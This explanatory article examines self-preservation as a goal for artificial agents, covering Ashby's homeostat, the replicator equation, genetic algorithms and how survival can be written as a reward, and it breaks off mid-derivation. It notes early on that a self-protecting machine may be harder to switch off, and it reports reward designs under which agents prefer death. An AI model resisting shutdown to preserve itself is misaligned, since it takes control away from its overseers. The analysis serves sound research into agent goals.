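# Staying alive as a goal for artificial agents: evolved drives, designed rewards and the gap between them

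## What does it mean for an agent to have staying alive as its goal?

Self-preservation is behaviour by which a system keeps itself in working order. Animals eat, drink, shelter and run from predators. Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers have built machines that do a few comparable things, such as recharging their own batteries. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and cybernetics (the older study of feedback and control) have used these machines to study what survival behaviour consists of and whether a machine could have staying alive as a goal of its own. The answer matters in practice because a machine that protects itself may be harder to switch off.

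An observer who says that an agent "wants to survive" is describing what its behaviour achieves, not what produces it. A robot that crosses the room to its charger when its battery runs low may contain nothing more than a switch that starts the search when the voltage drops. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) traces the idea of such a robot back to Grey Walter, whose simple machines explored a room and recharged themselves at a station. A rabbit that bolts from a fox has more going on inside it, including fear, but it can fear the fox without having any notion of death.

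The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby based his method on this separation. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on Ashby's work, Di Paolo (2006) says that Ashby treated the organism as a purposeless machine, so that its apparent purposes became something to explain.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. Yoshida simulated a very small one, a forager on a three-by-three grid. At each step it moves one square or eats. Its battery holds up to 100 points and loses one every step. One kind of object on the grid restores five points, and another halves the forager's chance of surviving the next step. The forager starts with no information about which is which.

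The forager's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, given what it has observed so far. Part of a policy might be "below 30 points, go and eat". A reward function is a rule that gives a learning agent a number after each step, and the agent learns to make the total as large as it can. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer sets this rule beforehand (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*). The forager's reward function might give it a reward of 1 for every step on which the battery is not empty.

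A fixed loss is a score that someone defines before training and the training procedure lowers by adjusting the system's parameters. For example, an engineer could record an expert forager's moves and penalise a robot whenever its moves differ. The robot might then become very good at staying charged, although the loss does not measure its battery level.

In biology, fitness is the expected number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. In an engineered search, it is the score an engineer uses to choose which candidates to keep. A robot that nobody copies has no fitness in the biological sense. The robot would have something like biological fitness if a workshop made new robots every week from the programs of those still running.

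Reward, loss and fitness can all exist outside the robot, in a training script or in the workshop's habits, whereas a drive is an internal signal, such as hunger, that grows with a need and makes relieving that need rewarding. In the forager, it could be a number that rises as the battery charge falls.

### Three facts behind one word

"Survival" can mean the result of a selection process, something a designer rewards, or something an agent itself aims at. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

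If a hundred foraging robots each follow a different random policy that never changes, most will run out of charge within a few days. The rest happen to have policies that take them past food often enough, and to a visitor they would look intent on staying charged. Yet nobody rewarded them, and none of them needs any representation of its battery. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) calls the biological version, "the dead cannot breed", a truism.

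Suppose a designer trains a single robot, with no rivals, by giving it a point for every step it stays charged, and a lamp hangs over the charger throughout training. The designer is rewarding survival, but the robot may learn to head for the lamp. The lamp would then be a proxy for survival, which means it goes along with survival in one setting but may not in another. If the lamp were moved to the far wall, a robot that had learned this would walk there and run out of charge.

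In the remaining case, an engineer writes a planning program that predicts a robot's battery level along every available route and takes the route that should keep the robot running longest. This robot's goal is survival, though it has no training history and no ancestors. Survival would still be its goal even if poor predictions left it with a dead battery within the hour.

A long life is weak evidence that an agent aims to stay alive. A better test is to change the agent's circumstances and see whether it still chooses actions for their expected effect on its survival. Agents will often pass this test only to a degree. For example, a rabbit finds a new way to its burrow when a fence blocks the old one, but it also eats poisoned bait.

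### What is it that persists?

Suppose the robot's motor burns out and its owner copies the program into a new chassis. The program has survived the loss of the body, or, if the robot learned, its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) have. If the workshop goes on copying with small changes, eventually none of the original weights may remain, but the copies still form a lineage, an unbroken line of descent. A type can return even after its lineage has ended, for example if the factory scraps every robot of a model and a rival later builds the same design from the drawings.

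A goal of "staying alive" is incomplete until someone specifies what has to survive. A reward for battery charge encourages an agent to keep its current body running, but an agent that aimed to preserve its weights could let the battery run down once they were backed up.

Natural selection works on replicators, things whose copies inherit their differences, so that some versions can become more common than others. It favours a body's survival to the extent that survival leads to more copies, and sometimes it does not. Pacific salmon swim up a river, spawn, and die a week or two later. *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) explains that hormones from the maturing gonads raise the output of corticosteroids, which release energy for reproduction but also weaken the immune defences, and the liver, kidneys, heart and other organs deteriorate quickly. Blocking sexual maturation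 can prevent this kind of death and lengthen life dramatically, so the salmon's body is capable of living much longer than it normally does.

In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, a review of animals that breed once, Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) class the death of sockeye salmon after breeding as programmed and say that the fish do not die directly of exhaustion. Reproduction does use most of their energy, though. Hendry and Berg put the share used between entering fresh water and death at 74.1% in females and 66.1% in males.

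Selection can favour breeding once and then dying. Suppose a fish keeps some energy in reserve, lays 1,000 eggs a season and has a 50% chance of surviving to the next. Its expected lifetime total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000 eggs. A fish that puts all its energy into one season and lays 3,000 eggs before it dies does better, if the eggs of both are equally likely to grow up. But if the first fish's chance of surviving to the next season is 80%, its expected total rises to 5,000, and it does better than the fish that breeds once. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez find that a dangerous and exhausting breeding migration is among the main conditions associated with breeding once. They count about 5,000 species that do so among the million that zoologists have named, around 0.5%. Even among salmon, some hatchery-raised male chinook recover and spawn a second or third time.

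The honeybee is a different case, because a worker typically has no offspring to trade her life for. When she stings, the sting tears out of her body and kills her, while the detached sting delivers more venom and releases an alarm scent. *Appetite for self-destruction* (Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues, 2014) explains such behaviour by inclusive fitness, which also counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction. Selection favours a worker's self-sacrifice when it adds more to her inclusive fitness than a defence she would survive.

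They also looked for the same thing in stingless bees, which can only bite. They provoked guards into biting a felt flag, then gripped the bees' wings with forceps and pulled. A bee could let go and fly off, or hold on until the damage left her unable to fly. Some bees held on in all six species tested this way, from 7% in one species to 83% in *Trigona hyalinata*. The test used forceps rather than a predator and doesn't show what a bee feels, but it does show that animals produced by natural selection don't always escape when they can.

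### The homeostat and the viability zone

Ashby wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply. He observed that a dead horse contains the same matter as a live one, yet the two "fetch quite different prices in the market". He proposed that each species has essential variables, quantities that must stay within limits for the animal to stay alive. A man's systolic blood pressure is essential because a fall from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one is trivial. An experimenter can find the essential variables by starting animals off from many different states and seeing which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Survival then means that no essential variable leaves its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it helps to keep them there. Ashby set aside behaviour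 that serves the species, so his account does not cover the salmon's last journey to spawn.

Machines that hold a quantity steady existed before Ashby's homeostat, and his own examples are the thermostat and James Watt's governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines. The homeostat, which he finished in 1948, was an early machine that could also change its own wiring when the wiring failed to keep it within limits. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sent the others a current that depended on how far its magnet had swung from the centre. Depending on the strength and direction of these connections, the magnets either settled or swung further and further out. If a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch replaced that unit's connections with another set, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch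 kept stepping until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25 positions each, which allowed 390,625 combinations.

In one test of the homeostat, the operator reversed a connection, which made a magnet unstable, and the first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth held. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had planned for when the machine was built. The homeostat became unstable, then settled into connections that worked with the fibre in place. It lost its balance again when he removed the fibre. Ashby remarks that an ordinary autopilot with its controls connected backwards would instead keep steepening the roll to the end.

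The homeostat complicates the test with the lamp. It recovers from changes its designer never planned for, without predicting anything or choosing an action for its effect. It drops bad settings and keeps good ones, which is selection inside a single machine; Ashby himself wrote of a natural selection of behaviour patterns. So recovery in new circumstances does not prove an aim either, unless we also know how the agent recovers. The homeostat is also not keeping itself alive in any strong sense, since a magnet at 45 degrees does it no harm.

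Di Paolo raises a related difficulty. If an animal can survive a variable leaving its limits, in what sense is that variable essential? Part of the answer is in *Design for a Brain*, where Ashby requires the rewiring to begin before the variables reach the extremes compatible with life. There are then two boundaries, one that triggers rewiring and a wider one beyond which the animal dies. The gap between them matters a good deal for a machine that searches at random, because every failed trial uses up some of it.

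Later researchers call the set of values within which the system survives its viability zone. Yoshida draws it for an animal with two essential variables, energy and water: a patch on a plane, with the best state marked inside it. The animal counts as alive while its state lies in the patch. For the simulated forager he softens the edge. With battery level $E$, and provided it has not eaten the harmful object, its chance of surviving the next step is

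$$f(E)=\exp\left\{-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right\}.$$

At 60 points, the agent is certain to survive. At 50 or 70, its chance of surviving is about 90% per step, or 37% over ten steps at that level. At 20 or 100, the chance is about 20% per step, so in this environment a full battery is as dangerous as a nearly empty one.

### Three routes to self-protection

A designer who wants a machine to stay in its viability zone can reward it for doing so, either directly or through a drive whose relief counts as reward. Selection can produce the same behavior without a reward if machines that last longer leave more copies. Self-protection can also follow from another task. A robot that plans parcel deliveries, and can predict that it will deliver nothing with a flat battery, will recharge so that it can make the deliveries.

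Survival is an instrumental goal for the parcel robot, which pursues it only because it helps with another goal. An agent pursues an intrinsic objective for its own sake. A written reward or a history of selection may produce an intrinsic objective of staying alive, or only a habit of walking towards lamps. Rewards, selection and instrumental reasons can also combine in one machine. An engineer might reward robots for staying charged, copy the ones that last longest and then give the copies parcels to carry. It would then take some work to find out why any of the copies goes to the charger.

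## How does natural selection differ from training on a fixed loss?

Training on a fixed loss changes one system a little at a time. Suppose a robot goes to its charger whenever its battery falls below some threshold $\theta$, and an engineer wants it to imitate an expert that goes at 30 points. She can make the loss the squared difference, $L(\theta)=(\theta-30)^2$, and lower it by gradient descent. The training program works out the slope of the loss at the current threshold and moves the threshold a small distance downhill:

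$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\frac{dL}{d\theta}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. At a threshold of 50 the slope is 40, so a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the threshold by 4, to 46. The next step lowers it to 42.8, and with further steps it approaches 30. A neural network has far more parameters, but the same rule applies to each of them.

Selection can also lower the typical threshold in a workshop of robots from about 50 to about 30 without changing any individual robot's threshold. Suppose the workshop keeps copying the robots that are still running and scraps the ones that have stopped. Type A (threshold 30) has a net growth rate, copies made minus robots scrapped, of 0.3 per robot per week, and type B (threshold 50) has a rate of 0.1. If type A starts as 10% of the robots, it is the majority after 11 weeks.

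### The replicator equation

The equation for this takes only a few lines to derive. Let $n_i$ be the number of individuals of type $i$, and let $f_i$ be the type's fitness, measured here as a growth rate: births minus deaths, per individual, per unit of time. Then

$$\frac{dn_i}{dt}=f_i n_i.$$

The share of type $i$ in the population is $x_i=n_i/N$, where $N$ is the total number. Adding up the growth of all the types gives $dN/dt=\bar f N$, where $\bar f=\sum_j x_j f_j$ is the mean fitness. The quotient rule then gives the rate at which the share changes:

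$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{N}\frac{dn_i}{dt}-\frac{n_i}{N^2}\frac{dN}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

This is the replicator equation. In the workshop, the mean fitness starts at 0.12, so at first the share of As rises by 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.12), or 1.8 percentage points a week.

Gradient descent changes the parameters of a single system, whereas the replicator equation describes how the shares of fixed types change. Gradient descent follows the slope of a loss, which a training program computes from a formula that somebody wrote. In the workshop, shares change because the types grow at different rates, and nobody has to compute the mean fitness or even know that there are two types. The mean appears in the equation only because shares must add up to one, so a type's share rises only if it grows faster than average.

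Gradient descent can also reach a threshold that no robot has had before, such as 46, but selection alone can't. A type with a share of zero stays at zero because $x_i$ multiplies everything on the right-hand side. New types have to come from another source, usually copying errors.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, notes that the same equation describes Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The hypotheses are the replicators, and a hypothesis that gave the evidence a higher probability has a higher fitness. The equation applies to hypotheses even though they don't reproduce or want anything, so it doesn't require organisms to want to survive.

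### When fitness is constant

If every $f_i$ is a fixed number, selection does climb. Mean fitness then changes only because the shares change, so

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i f_i\,x_i(f_i-\bar f)=\sum_i x_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The last expression is the variance in fitness, which is never negative, so mean fitness rises as long as the types differ in fitness. This is the simplest version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) also gives the exact solution, in which each type's share at time $t$ is its starting share multiplied by $e^{f_i t}$, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Eventually the fittest of the initial types takes over the whole population.

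This looks like gradient ascent on mean fitness, or equivalently gradient descent on a loss equal to minus the mean fitness, but it doesn't follow the ordinary gradient. When the shares have to add up to one, the ordinary gradient changes each type's share in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average across types, with every type counted equally. In the workshop, that average is 0.2, so the share of As would rise at a rate of 0.1 whether they made up 1% of the robots or 90%, and even if there were no As to copy.

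Selection follows the natural gradient, which differs from the ordinary gradient in how it measures distance. Ordinary distance treats a change of one percentage point as equally large wherever it happens. The Fisher metric measures the distance between two populations by how easily an observer could tell them apart from random samples. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a rare type and can be detected with a much smaller sample than a rise from 50% to 51%, so it is about four times as long on the Fisher metric. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) shows that, of all small changes that are equally easy to detect, a step along the natural gradient raises expected fitness the most. Calculating this step for a list of shares gives the replicator equation, with its factor $x_i$ and mean $\bar f$.

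The equivalence is exact, but it applies to the shares of types in a population, not to the genes of an organism or the weights of a network. Otwinowski and LaMont show that when a trait follows a bell curve, its average moves up the slope of mean fitness at a speed proportional to the trait's variance. If every robot in the workshop had a threshold of 50, the variance would be zero and selection would not change it, even if 49 were much better. Gradient descent could still improve any one of those robots without the others.

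Something close to selection can also happen inside ordinary training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model on 1,500 transcripts until it answered about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labeled A and refused if they were labeled B. Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions labeled A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The reward changed which policy the model expressed but left the two policies largely unchanged.

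Barzdukas and colleagues also prove, for an idealised mixture of fixed policies, that gradient ascent drives the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward towards zero. Their model only partly matches the replicator equation. Two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio under selection, but in the model, if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. They also built the mixture by hand and do not expect it to closely resemble a failure that arises naturally.

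### The prisoner's dilemma

The growth rates in the workshop were fixed numbers. In living populations, fitness usually depends on which other types are present and how common they are, which biologists call frequency dependence. A standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

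Suppose these payoffs are growth rates, individuals meet at random, and the offspring of cooperators cooperate while the offspring of defectors defect. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is $3x$ and a defector's is $5x+(1-x)=1+4x$. Defectors are ahead by $1+x$, whatever the mixture, so the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x(1-x)(1+x),$$

and the mean fitness is $\bar f=1+3x-x^2$. Starting from 99% cooperators, the population goes through these stages:

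| Time | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 4.2 | 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 6.6 | 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Selection always increases the share of the fitter type, but mean fitness falls towards 1, and even the fitter type ends up with about a fifth of its initial growth rate. Gradient ascent on mean fitness would have moved the population in the opposite direction, to 100% cooperators.

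Fisher's variance term is still there, but it now has company. When fitness itself changes, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i x_i(f_i-\bar f)^2+\sum_i x_i\frac{df_i}{dt}.$$

At the start, fitter defectors replace cooperators, which raises mean fitness at a rate of 0.039 per unit of time. But each additional defector also lowers everyone's fitness, which reduces the mean at a rate of 0.059. Overall, mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.020.

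Suppose both types also die at a rate of 2. Subtracting 2 from both growth rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the shares follow the same path as before. But the population now grows only until the cooperators fall to about 38%, then shrinks towards extinction. The replicator equation contains only differences in fitness, so it predicts the same shares whether the population is thriving or dying out.

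Biologists see versions of this in organisms that share a common good that takes resources to produce. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015), in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, explain that defectors who use the good without contributing can deplete it until the population collapses. They also describe how cooperation can recover when the population doesn't mix at random. When a population shrinks and lives in separate places, chance leaves some places with mostly cooperators, and those places grow more. Cooperators can then increase overall even though defectors outgrow them in every place. The slide in the table therefore depends on random mixing as well as on the payoffs.

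Selection in the prisoner's dilemma still has a direction, because the share of defectors always rises. A population of only defectors is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few invading cooperators do worse than the residents and disappear. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) restates a general result: near an evolutionarily stable state, a measure of the information separating the population from that state falls steadily under the replicator equation. A population's average payoff can therefore fall while the population moves closer to a stable state.

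Mean fitness does rise in some interactions. Harper and Safyan give the condition that fitness must depend linearly on the types' shares of the population and the payoff table must be symmetric, meaning that whenever two types meet, both get the same payoff. An early use of the replicator equation, for the variants of a single gene, has this form. Jaćimović states the linear case without the symmetry condition, but the prisoner's dilemma is also linear, and mean fitness falls there because the payoffs are unequal, with a defector getting 5 from a meeting that gives the cooperator nothing.

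### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, selection loses even its direction. Let a win add 1 to an individual's growth rate and a loss subtract 1, and let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(s-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(r-s),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=s(p-r).$$

Suppose 60% of the population is rock, with 20% each of paper and scissors. Paper does best and spreads. That gives scissors an advantage, and once scissors are common, rock does well again. Mean fitness stays at zero because every win is another player's loss. The product of the three shares, $rps$, is also constant, because its proportional growth rate is $(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)=0$. The population therefore follows a closed loop on which that product stays at 0.024, and it returns to 60%, 20% and 20%.

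At every point on this loop, selection follows the natural gradient calculated with the fitnesses held at their current values. But the fitnesses keep changing, so the steps never add up to any progress.

Rock-paper-scissors is one case of a wider result. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) study two-player games in which the roles are interchangeable and one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the population follows the continuous replicator equation, with no mutation. If there is some mixture of all the types in which none has an advantage, then from almost any starting point the population keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, a property called Poincaré recurrence. By the lemma, no continuous function of the population, apart from a constant, can then keep rising or keep falling as the population changes.

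If such a function had risen by some definite amount, it would have to fall again when the population returned to near its starting point. This applies to mean fitness, diversity, complexity and anything else that changes smoothly with the make-up of the population. The function must be continuous, because otherwise one could label each state by the time elapsed since some chosen start, and that label would always rise. But two nearly identical populations could then have very different labels, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues reasonably doubt that such a function would meaningfully measure progress.

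The outcome also depends on the other conditions. If a win is worth 2 and a loss −1, the population spirals in to equal thirds. If generations are separate instead of overlapping continuously, the population in the original game spirals outwards. And if one type is better than the rest, there is no balanced mixture and that type takes over. Suppose robots compete for a single charger and a robot's payoff is its own speed minus its opponent's. Average speed rises until only the fastest type remains, but mean payoff stays at zero throughout, so mean fitness doesn't reflect the improvement.

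Gradient methods can also cycle. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that, away from certain boundaries, an agent that keeps adjusting itself to beat its current self in one of these games will move in circles, and that a group of agents adjusting to one another will also orbit without settling. A system that learns by playing against copies of itself has no fixed loss in the sense used here, because what counts as a good move changes as the copies learn. The difference between climbing and cycling therefore depends on whether the source of the signal stays fixed while the learner or the population changes, not on whether the method uses calculus. The dispute over whether evolution is a good model of AI training is partly about how much weight to put on that difference.

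### Copying with errors

Copying is never perfect, and errors can favour a replicator that copies itself slowly. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, work through a model with two strains that do not interact. Strain A makes copies 1.1 times as fast as strain B, but mutations ruin its copies more often. A strain's overall growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by the fraction of copies that still work:

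$$\text{growth}=\sigma e^{-\alpha\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the copying speed, $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $\alpha$ measures how vulnerable the strain is to mutations. $\alpha$ is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. At a mutation rate of 0.1, A outgrows B, 1.06 to 0.98. At a mutation rate of 1, B outgrows A, 0.82 to 0.74. The two grow equally fast at a mutation rate of about 0.48.

Wilke and colleagues tested the idea in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), using computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for space. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the low mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates.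 In every pair, the faster program won when mutations were rare and the slower one won when they were common. According to Wilke and Adami, in two pairs the program that lost when mutations were common could copy itself more than ten times as fast as the winner in the absence of mutations.

Biologists call this survival of the flattest. On a graph of fitness against genotype, the fast program sits on a tall, narrow peak, and most of its mutants are much less fit. The slow program sits on a low, broad hill, where mutants do nearly as well as their parent. If we count only offspring that can themselves reproduce, as the definition of fitness requires, the slow program is fitter at high mutation rates. Timing a single program isn't enough to determine this, because the result depends on how well its mutants and their descendants reproduce.

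Wilke and Adami wrote in 2003 that virologists had not yet clearly demonstrated the effect. In an often-cited experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over if it made up a tenth of the starting population but not if it made up a thousandth, and chance or frequency dependence could have explained that equally well. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that other researchers later extended the digital-organism work to phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. There is also evidence of the effect in a very different kind of software. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became less frequent as populations evolved at a high mutation rate, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more frequent.

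Mutation also breaks the guarantee that mean fitness rises when each type's fitness is constant. In a population made up entirely of the fittest type, the first harmful copying errors lower the mean, which then settles below its maximum as selection and mutation reach a balance. In some models, a population with a high enough mutation rate loses the fittest genotype altogether, which biologists call an error catastrophe. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) finds in a very simplified model that this happens when the fittest type's advantage over its mutants as a group drops to zero. The paper argues that, in that respect, an error catastrophe resembles the selection of a type that better tolerates mutation.

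### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that uses selection and mutation for a purpose somebody has chosen. An engineer who wants better foraging robots might generate 100 random control programs, run each in a simulation, and give it a point for every step on which the robot's battery isn't empty. The algorithm copies high-scoring programs more often than low-scoring ones, alters the copies slightly, perhaps mixes parts of two parents, and repeats this for many generations. It doesn't require the slope of the score, so engineers use such methods when they can't calculate that slope.

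The population in an algorithm can change in the same way as one in nature. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that when a genetic algorithm copies candidates in proportion to their scores, its selection step is equivalent to natural selection in population genetics. Many algorithms use a cruder rule, such as discarding every candidate below a certain rank. Others, including natural evolution strategies, replace the individuals almost entirely with an average and a spread that describe the population. They draw samples, then move the average and the spread along the natural gradient of the expected score. Evolution and gradient ascent differ little in these methods, which Jaćimović uses to explain the replicator equation.

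A genetic algorithm, unlike natural selection, uses a score that an engineer wrote. The score stays the same however the population changes, just as a fixed loss does. If she scored simulated robots on distance travelled, the algorithm would favour a robot that drove at full speed until its battery died over one that stayed charged and went nowhere. The algorithm could still copy the first robot's program after the battery died, because the program is stored in a file. An organism has to stay alive long enough to reproduce, whereas in a genetic algorithm survival matters only if the score depends on it.

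An engineer can give up some of this control. If she scores each robot by how often it beats the others to a charger, each program's score depends on the rest of the population, so frequency dependence returns, along with the cycles it can cause. She still writes the rules of the contest but no longer decides which programs do well in it. If she goes further and lets robots copy themselves whenever they have spare energy, there is no longer a score, and the robots become a simulated population with births and deaths.

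### Does evolution maximise fitness?

Evolution maximises fitness in the simplest model, where each type's fitness is constant, copying is exact and the population is so large that chance plays no part. Mean fitness then rises until the fittest type present has taken over, though a much fitter type may be possible.

The claim can fail if any of these conditions is relaxed. Frequency dependence can lower mean fitness, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or keep it constant while the population cycles. Mutation can keep mean fitness below the peak. Chance can also eliminate a useful mutation, because it begins in a single individual. Otwinowski and LaMont note that in a standard model of a finite population, a new genotype with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of dying out.

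Fisher's theorem doesn't support the claim. The variance in fitness gives only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from shifts in each type's share of the population, and the rest of the change can outweigh it. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, cites the mathematician Warren Ewens's view that the theorem "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". Baez offers a replacement that doesn't require constant fitness, in which the variance determines how fast the make-up of the population changes, measured by the Fisher metric. This holds for the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, but it describes only the speed of change, so it also applies to a population that keeps cycling through the same states.

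*Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) keeps the word "maximises" but applies it to the information about the environment that the population captures. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) describes selection as reducing the information that a population still lacks about an evolutionarily stable state, if one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population "learns" in Harper's sense as it moves towards universal defection. Both are legitimate descriptions of the mathematics, but neither implies that the population is trying to increase some quantity, and the lemma on recurrent dynamics shows that some populations have no such quantity.

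Biologists can still use the phrase for a narrower purpose, such as comparing fish that breed once with fish that breed repeatedly. The strategy with more expected offspring will spread if it keeps that lead as it becomes common. If the spawning grounds filled up and late eggs did worse because of the crowding, biologists would have to recalculate each strategy's expected offspring for every mixture of the two kinds of fish.

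## How can staying alive be written as a reward?

Training a single agent involves no selection through births and deaths, so a designer who wants the agent to stay alive has to write a reward. She can reward it for each step it survives, for how safe each step was, or for relieving a need such as hunger. Any of these rewards can produce an agent that looks after itself, but each can also rank a policy with a lower chance of survival above one with a higher chance.

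### One point for every step alive

The simplest rule gives the agent one point for every step on which it is alive. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards: a point earned one step from now counts as $\gamma$ points today, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent runs the same risk $p$ of dying on every step, its value $V$ (the discounted total it can expect) is one point now plus, if it survives, the same value again a step later:

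$$V=1+\gamma(1-p)V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of death per step, the agent lives for 100 steps on average and its value is about 50. Cutting the risk to 0.1% lengthens its average life to 1,000 steps but raises its value only to about 91. Another tenfold cut in risk adds about 8 points, because even an agent that lived forever would have a value of 100.

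The discount factor and the chance of survival enter the formula only as a product, so a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as an extra, unavoidable 1% risk of death on every step. Compared with that, the difference between a real risk of 0.1% and one of 0.01% is small.

The agent still prefers the lower risk if everything else is equal, but a large enough reward can outweigh the risk. A 10% risk of immediate death reduces the expected score of the agent with a value of 91 by about 9 points, so it would accept that risk for a one-off bonus of 10. The timing of the risk matters too. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent prefers 100 safe steps followed by certain death, worth 63 points, to a coin toss between dying after one step and living forever, worth 50.5. At a discount factor of 0.999, it prefers the coin toss, which is then worth about 500 points against 95.

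### Adding a constant to every reward

If an agent never dies, adding the same constant to all its rewards doesn't change which policy is best, because the total for every policy rises by the same amount. This no longer holds if the agent can die, because it collects the constant only while it is alive. Suppose the designer subtracts two points from every reward in the example above, so that the agent now gets −1 for each step it is alive. Its value is then about −50 if the risk of death per step is 1% and −91 if the risk is 0.1%. Dying at once is worth zero, so the best policy is now to die as soon as possible instead of living as long as possible.

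*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. In the paper's model, an agent dies when its environment stops sending it observations and rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that AIXI behaves exactly as if death were a state with zero reward forever. Nobody has to program that zero, because the agent receives nothing once the rewards stop.

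They then consider a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, as on a scale from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death as long as it has an alternative worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, as they can be on a scale from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome, so the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

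The same thing can happen in more ordinary designs. Designers often give a robot a small penalty per step so that it will hurry. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point per step and earns 50 points for a parcel that takes 100 steps to deliver. At a discount factor of 0.99, making the delivery is worth −45 points. If falling down the stairs ends the run, the robot scores higher by falling. A designer can prevent this by giving death its own explicit reward and shifting that reward whenever she shifts the others.

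Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard.

An agent with only one life also can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one with a 10% risk of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the probability of the risky world at only 11%, even if that is the world it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it follows falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped. Most simulated agents avoid this problem because the program restarts them after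 each death and lets them keep what they have learned.

### The log of the chance of surviving

One point per step rewards a narrow escape as much as a perfectly safe step. Yoshida instead makes the reward depend on the danger, by setting it equal to the logarithm of the chance of surviving the step:

$$r_t=\log P(\text{alive at }t+1\mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings. A step with no risk earns 0, a step with a 50% chance of survival earns −0.69, and one with a 1% chance earns −4.6.

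The logarithm turns a product into a sum. For one particular sequence of states $\tau$, the chance of surviving all of it is the product of the chances for each step, so the total reward is the log of the chance of surviving that sequence. But the same policy $\pi$ can lead to many different sequences, depending on luck. Its overall chance of survival is an average over them, and reinforcement learning maximises the average of the logs instead. The average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards:

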